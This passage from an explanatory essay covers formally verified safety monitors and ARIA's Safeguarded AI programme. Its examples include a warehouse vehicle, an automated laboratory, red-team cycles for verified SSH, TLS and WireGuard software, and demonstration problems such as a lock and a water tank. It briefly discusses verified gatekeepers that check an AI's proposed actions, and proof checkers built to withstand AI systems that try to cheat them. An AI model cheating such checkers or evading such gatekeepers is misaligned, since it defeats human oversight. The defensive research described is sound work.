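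They tested the monitors only in a simulator, with perfect sensors. The car never violated the safety property, and the controller monitor rarely had to intervene. But with the better type of controller, the plant monitor's check failed between 4% and 14% of the time on two of the courses, and 66% of the time on the third, where the car averaged 29.5 m/s.

Bohrer and colleagues' conclusion that the model's assumptions hold in practice is fair for the first two courses, where faster versions of the controller broke the assumptions more often but still met them most of the time. On the fast course, the proof didn't apply for about two-thirds of the drive, so the car's good record there is ordinary evidence from simulation testing. The warehouse vehicle should do better because it moves slowly in a straight line, but its engineers would still have to measure how often the plant monitor's check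 fails.

Researchers have since tried to make the method more robust. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* mentions a new foundation based on mathematical games, which also supports a wider range of models.

### An automated laboratory

The warehouse proof has to deal with only one hazard, a collision, and a single distance measures how close it is. *Safe-SDL* (2026) applies similar methods to "self-driving laboratories", where AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. It warns that a valid command can still be unsafe. For example, an instruction to add one liquid to another can cause an explosion even if it is correctly written and within the robot's abilities.

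*Safe-SDL* defines the safe states by a list of conditions on temperatures, pressures, robot positions and which chemicals may come into contact. A controller uses barrier functions to make the smallest change to each command that keeps every condition true. This works well for conditions that engineers can measure, such as keeping a heater below 80 °C or a robot arm out of a certain area.

Listing the dangerous combinations is the difficult part. A laboratory with 200 chemicals has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three, and the danger can also depend on order, amounts and temperature. Nobody has tested most of those combinations. In biological laboratories, a product may also be dangerous after it leaves the building. Automation also removes the human chemist, who might notice that something smells wrong.

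A laboratory also lacks an action as dependable as braking. If a reaction produces heat, switching everything off stops the cooling too, and the reaction may run out of control. Past some temperature, even full cooling may not be enough. *Safe-SDL* assumes that the controls have enough influence over whatever matters for safety, and engineers would have to show this for each reaction.

As a further safeguard, the system borrows transactions from databases. It reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the result against the safety conditions, and only then carries it out. If something fails, it aborts and rolls back. But a robot can't undo some steps, such as mixing two chemicals, so most of the protection has to come from the checks before the operation, which depend on the simulation.

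Engineers could still verify a laboratory that ran only a few approved procedures with well-understood chemicals. It would be much less useful for discovering new reactions, which is one of the main reasons to build an automated laboratory.

### A specimen assurance statement

Suppose the warehouse engineers allow for sensor errors and a wet floor, rely on the fence to keep people out, and produce the monitor's code with a tool like VeriPhy. They could then publish a statement like this one:

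| Status | Statement |
|---|---|
| Proved | In the model, the vehicle never drives into a fixed obstacle, whatever the planner asks for and however long the vehicle runs |
| Proved | The monitor's machine code applies the stopping rule correctly, including when numbers are rounded or too large |
| Assumed | The vehicle never accelerates faster than 1 m/s², and full braking slows it by at least 1 m/s² on a wet or dry floor with any permitted load |
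| Assumed | The laser detects every obstacle within 4 metres and is correct to within 5 centimetres, and the speedometer is correct to within 0.1 m/s |
| Assumed | Obstacles stay where they are, and nobody is in the aisle while the gates are locked |
| Assumed | The proof checkers, processor and drivers work as specified, and the planner can't change the monitor |
| Monitored | The vehicle passes a brake test before it enters the aisle |
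| Monitored | The gates stay locked, the monitor runs at least every 0.1 seconds, and the sensor readings fit the model of the vehicle's motion. If any of these checks fails, the vehicle brakes, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will stop in time |
| Unclaimed | The safety of anyone who gets past the fence, or of people near goods that fall from the shelves or the vehicle |
| Unclaimed | Protection against someone who tampers with the brakes, laser or monitor |
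| Unclaimed | Prompt delivery, or safe operation in any other aisle |

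## Demonstration problems that build towards larger systems

The warehouse proof covers one vehicle in one aisle, and making it longer would not turn it into a proof about a power grid, so researchers need problems in between. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the main attempt to fund work on them. Its preferred targets form a "tractability ladder", in which the early ones are useful in themselves and build the skills needed for later ones.

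### What makes a small problem informative

A good demonstration problem adds one new difficulty to something people have already done. HACMS, DARPA's programme on hacker-resistant vehicles, changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its success which change mattered most. Failures are even harder to interpret. If a team gives up on verifying a laboratory with machine-learned vision, poorly understood chemicals and a disputed definition of harm, nobody will know which of these caused the failure.

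People outside the team should be able to judge the specification. For an internet protocol, they can compare the specification with the published standard. Outsiders also notice omissions that a team has got used to, such as IronFleet's missing rule about repeated requests.

Hackers who test a verified system should be free to attack the proof's assumptions as well as the code. If they may attack only the proved code, they will probably find little. A fair test of a warehouse vehicle, for example, would let them spill water in the aisle or climb the fence.

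Finally, others should be able to reuse the result. A verified cipher can go into a browser, an operating system and a programming language, and each new use tests its assumptions in a new setting. ARIA adds that a target should protect many other systems or sit at a point attackers must pass through, and should have a realistic deployment plan.

### Why ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million in funding and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper", which checks what the AI proposes to do.

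The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A non-profit organisation would get £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. Other teams would apply the result to domains ARIA suggested, including energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) lists nine teams in the applications part, two of them led from Oxford. Another team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical models of how it works.

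The main phase of the machine-learning work was due to start at the beginning of 2026, but ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have selected no team. The £18 million went into the tools instead.

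ARIA also dropped the second phase of the physical applications. That work was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safer route presumably protects fewer people if anyone can bypass it. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient. Dalrymple also cited software's much faster feedback loops as a practical reason for choosing it.

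ARIA did not list failure of the physical applications among these reasons. Existing projects were to continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. This is the agency's own account, and agencies have a motive to present a change of plan favourably. But considering more time for some of the physical teams fits that account better than a hidden failure. It doesn't show that the physical applications would have worked, since the phase that would have tested them on a larger scale never ran.

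### Eight weeks to build, attack and review

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified cybersecurity software. Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple, explains why in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install every fix, and computers that run critical infrastructure often can't stop for an update. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs before anyone looks for them. She admits that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system is still hard.

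The plan was to fund three to six "blue teams", typically of two to four people, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent "red team" to attack their work. They work in eight-week cycles:

- For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and verifies it against a declared specification and threat model, which describes what the attacker can do. The red team can watch everything.
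- For one week, the red team tries to break the components. It has to report how each attack went, with evidence that lets others reproduce any success.
- In the last week, the blue teams study the report and agree their next target with ARIA.

The cycles are short so that ARIA can adjust the difficulty as it goes, since nobody knows how quickly AI will get better at proof. Teams can keep ownership of their code but must publish every specification and proof.

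The budget also gives a rough idea of what this work costs, which DeepMind didn't disclose for its Signal proofs. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, so a team that completed seven cycles could spend £1.4 million, nearly half of a £3 million grant.

The HACMS hackers had six weeks with each vehicle, whereas this red team has one week and may have to test five components in that time. Its members can prepare while they watch, but each component still only has to survive a short test. The evidence would be stronger if teams kept building on the same component, so that the red team could return to it.

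The call also covers only attacks ARIA terms "pure cyber", which work by sending bits through wires. It leaves out attacks that trick staff, exploit wrong settings, tamper with software before delivery, or use physical leaks such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even flawless components would therefore leave more than half of the damage, and some attackers would switch to the methods that still worked.

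ARIA planned to notify the first applicants by 31 July 2026 and to start work on 1 September. It later promised on its funding page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", and no results from the first cycle seem to be public. Proposals for a second round were due by 31 October 2026 and decisions by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

### Three software problems

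**A proof checker** should come first, because every later proof depends on one. The goal is to prove that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. Candle already has such a proof for HOL Light, and ARIA notes that the MetaCoq project has verified a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic. The new challenge is to verify a checker that covers all of Lean or Rocq, runs at a practical speed, and holds up against AI systems searching for ways to cheat.

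The proof assumes that the logic is consistent and that the processor works. A red team would submit false theorems with proofs designed to get past the checker, including the kinds that Lean has wrongly accepted before. The checker would also have to accept Lean's existing library of mathematics without taking much longer than the current kernel, because a checker that rejected everything would pass the red team's test. Even if the project succeeded, people could still state the wrong theorem, and the checker would still accept the sorting program that always returns an empty list.

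**An SSH or TLS server** must also handle input from strangers on a network. Administrators use SSH to log in to distant machines, and TLS protects web traffic. For SSH, ARIA suggests proving that, whatever bytes arrive and however events overlap, the server follows the standard or rejects the input, never corrupts memory, and opens a session only for someone who has properly logged in.

Overlapping events matter because they can cause bugs like regreSSHion, found in the widely used program OpenSSH in 2024. The server gave each visitor a limited time to log in. When the time ran out, a signal interrupted whatever the server was doing and ran code that wasn't safe to run at that moment. If the server was rearranging its memory, an attacker could sometimes take over the whole machine. Developers had fixed the same fault in 2006 and accidentally brought it back in 2020, when a proof that they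 had to repeat after every change would have failed.

For TLS, the proof must also show that an attacker can't trick two machines into using a weaker cipher than the strongest one they both support. Researchers have verified much of TLS 1.3 in a reference implementation, so the open problem is to build and verify a fast, complete server that could replace the one a company uses now. AlphaProof Code has already verified a small program that uses Signal's protocol, but a public server must handle many hostile connections at once.

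ARIA lets the teams assume that the ciphers and the operating system are correct. For TLS, they may also ignore timing leaks and assume that something else checks the certificates that identify websites. To succeed, the server should work with existing clients and withstand the red team's attacks, and the proof should fail when someone puts an old bug back in. The server wouldn't stop a thief who logs in with an administrator's stolen key.

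**A WireGuard control plane** adds permissions that change while the system runs. WireGuard makes encrypted connections between pairs of machines, and the control plane decides which machines receive each other's keys. ARIA's proposed claim is that a device can find and reach only the machines the current policy allows, even when people add devices, replace keys or withdraw permission.

Withdrawing permission is difficult when a server may be cut off from the control plane. Suppose a company dismisses a contractor at noon and blocks her laptop. A disconnected server won't receive the change, so it will keep accepting her key. The company could make every permission expire after five minutes unless the control plane renews it. If all the clocks agree, she would then lose access by 12:05, but everyone else would also lose access if the control plane broke down for longer than five minutes.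 The specification has to state how long an old permission may last, and the right limit may differ between an office and a power station.

The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issues identities gives them to the right people. The red team could take over one legitimate laptop and try to reach other machines, both before and after the company blocks the laptop. The theorem would hold even if the company allowed every employee to reach every machine, so a successful demonstration would not show that the policy was sensible.

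ARIA's examples also include software that limits what an AI agent can send out or use, whatever the agent tries to do.

### Whether success in software carries over to the physical world

All three of these problems avoid what critics think is the hard part. ARIA argues for starting with cybersecurity because software attacked through a wire has a bounded set of weak points, which engineers can in principle describe completely. This reasoning supports the critics, since nobody can completely describe the weak points of a human body or a city.

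The May 2026 thesis separates two kinds of progress. "Scale" means how close verified work gets to real use, from toy examples to large programs that people maintain for years. "Scope" means the range of systems that can be modeled, such as ones with continuous motion, chance or learned parts. A verified SSH server would be a big step in scale but a small one in scope. If the blue teams succeed, power engineers will learn that verification can scale to real software, but little about whether anyone can model a grid.

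Failure would be more informative than success. If expert teams with plenty of AI can't write a good specification for SSH, which has a published standard, they are unlikely to manage one for a hospital. Physical systems also depend on secure software, since even a perfect model of a turbine won't keep it safe if an attacker can send the turbine commands. Dalrymple points out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for messages that used to travel on dedicated wires, and his leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect those connections.

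Verified software is probably necessary for verified infrastructure, so it is a sensible place to start, but it can't replace a physical demonstration. ARIA intends to move on to embedded systems and then to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. However, the programme finishes at the end of 2027, and the agency hasn't decided whether to hold another call for applications that year. The physical projects it funded earlier may provide relevant evidence sooner.

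### A mechanical lock and other challenges

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper ends with challenge problems, most of which are research programmes, such as extracting verifiable programs from neural networks. Each would be valuable, but it is hard to say when one would be finished. Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed projects in 2024 to give people somewhere to start. Omohundro's suggestion of formalising voting systems fits the criteria better, because the counting rules are public and any political party can look for a set of votes that the program counts wrongly.

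Zac Hatfield-Dodds proposed a more physical test, challenging supporters of provable safety to prove that a mechanical lock is secure. This is a good small problem because locks are cheap, everyone knows what they are for, and many people enjoy trying to open them.

A common door lock has a cylinder that can't turn while spring-loaded pins block it. The right key lifts each pin to the height at which it no longer blocks the cylinder. Five pins with six possible heights each give 6^5, or 7,776, combinations. In an ideal model, an engineer can easily prove that the cylinder turns only if all five pins are at the right height, so a thief without the key has to try thousands of combinations.

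Real locks are easier to open because their pin holes are never perfectly aligned. If the thief gently twists the cylinder, one pin jams before the others. When she lifts that pin to the right height, the cylinder turns slightly, the pin stays in place, and another one jams. She can therefore solve the pins one at a time, in at most 5 × 6 = 30 tries, plus some probing to find each jammed pin. The theorem about the ideal lock is true, but the thief uses information that the model left out, much as attackers do with Spectre.

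An engineer who added the crooked holes to the model would find that this lock isn't secure. Following Omohundro's approach, the engineer would then design a different lock. It might copy the heights from the key, close the keyhole, and only then test all five together, so that the thief learns nothing about any individual pin. A proof could then come close to the original claim about 7,776 combinations. Because a thief can also drill through the lock or take the door off its hinges, the proof would have to state which tools and forces it covers and for how long, and lock-pickers could test those limits in an afternoon.

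In 2024, Dickson knew of no safety proof for any engineered system in the physical world. A verified lock would provide a modest example, but it wouldn't help anyone model a virus.

### Three physical problems

**A water tank with a backup valve** adds moving parts that wear out. An AI system runs the pumps, and a verified monitor closes the backup valve if the tank gets too full. The warehouse vehicle has the same arrangement only on paper, so a working tank would test whether the assumptions still hold after months of use.

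Suppose the pumps can raise the water by 5 millimetres a second, the monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, and the valve takes 30 seconds to close. The water could rise 20 centimetres in the 40 seconds between one check and the valve fully closing after the next check. If the sensor can be wrong by 2 centimetres, the monitor must close the valve whenever the reading is within 22 centimetres of the top. The claim is that, under this rule, the tank never overflows, whatever the AI does.

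The valve is the weak point. If engineers close it 1,000 times without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million closures without a failure, or nearly six years at one a minute. Adding a second valve would help a lot if the two failed independently, but the same silt might jam both.

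Engineers can put such failure rates into the proof. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work at the University of Birmingham on "supermartingale certificates", which extend barrier functions to systems that involve chance. Each state *x* gets a number V(*x*) that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the average value of V after each step is never higher than its value before the step, then:

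> P(the system ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ V(starting state)

A tank that starts with V = 0.001 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever overflowing, if the model's failure rates are right.

For the test, the engineers would publish their limits, then let outsiders run the pumps, dirty the sensor and put silt in the valve. The tank passes if it never overflows while the assumptions hold, and if the assumptions rarely fail in ordinary use. The test would leave open what to do about systems that have no safe way to stop. Stopping a chemical reaction that has begun to overheat, for example, is much harder than closing a valve.

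**A camera that the proof depends on** adds a neural network that safety relies on. Engineers could remove the warehouse fence and use the camera and network to detect people. Using a neural network to run the pumps would teach little, because the monitor is designed to work regardless of what controls them.

The claim would then have two parts. One is a theorem that the vehicle stops in time if the camera reports every person before they come within a certain distance. The other is a measured limit on how often the camera fails to do so. As with a self-driving car's camera, the engineers would also need a limit on how long each failure lasts, and the people in the warehouse would have to resemble those in the tests.

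The developers should therefore freeze the network before outsiders choose the test scenes. The outsiders might send in someone kneeling, someone carrying a mirror and someone dressed as a stack of boxes. If the camera's failure rate stayed below the published limit, that would be good evidence about those scenes and similar ones, but not proof about everyone who might walk in.

**Sharing out power cuts** adds a safety rule that people dispute. Suppose a storm leaves a grid unable to supply 1,000 of its 10,000 homes for ten hours. A rule that the software must never cut off more homes than necessary would still allow it to leave the same 1,000 homes without power the whole time. If the software rotates the cuts among ten groups, each home loses power for an hour. If the rule exempts 1,000 homes where people use ventilators, each remaining home loses power for about 67 minutes, and people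 will argue about which homes should be exempt.

Once the grid company has a rule, engineers could try to prove that the software follows it in every shortage the grid model allows. They would assume that the model is accurate and that the list of protected homes is up to date. To test the rule itself, they could ask two groups of residents to each write a rule, then use a solver to find shortages in which the rules cut off different homes. The residents would discuss those cases and revise their rules.

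The demonstration would succeed if a regulator adopted a rule, people who lost electricity under it had a way to challenge it, and the engineers could prove that the system follows each amended version without starting the proof again. Some residents would still think the rule unfair. Unlike a grid, an AI system used in a hundred countries has no regulator who can settle such disputes.
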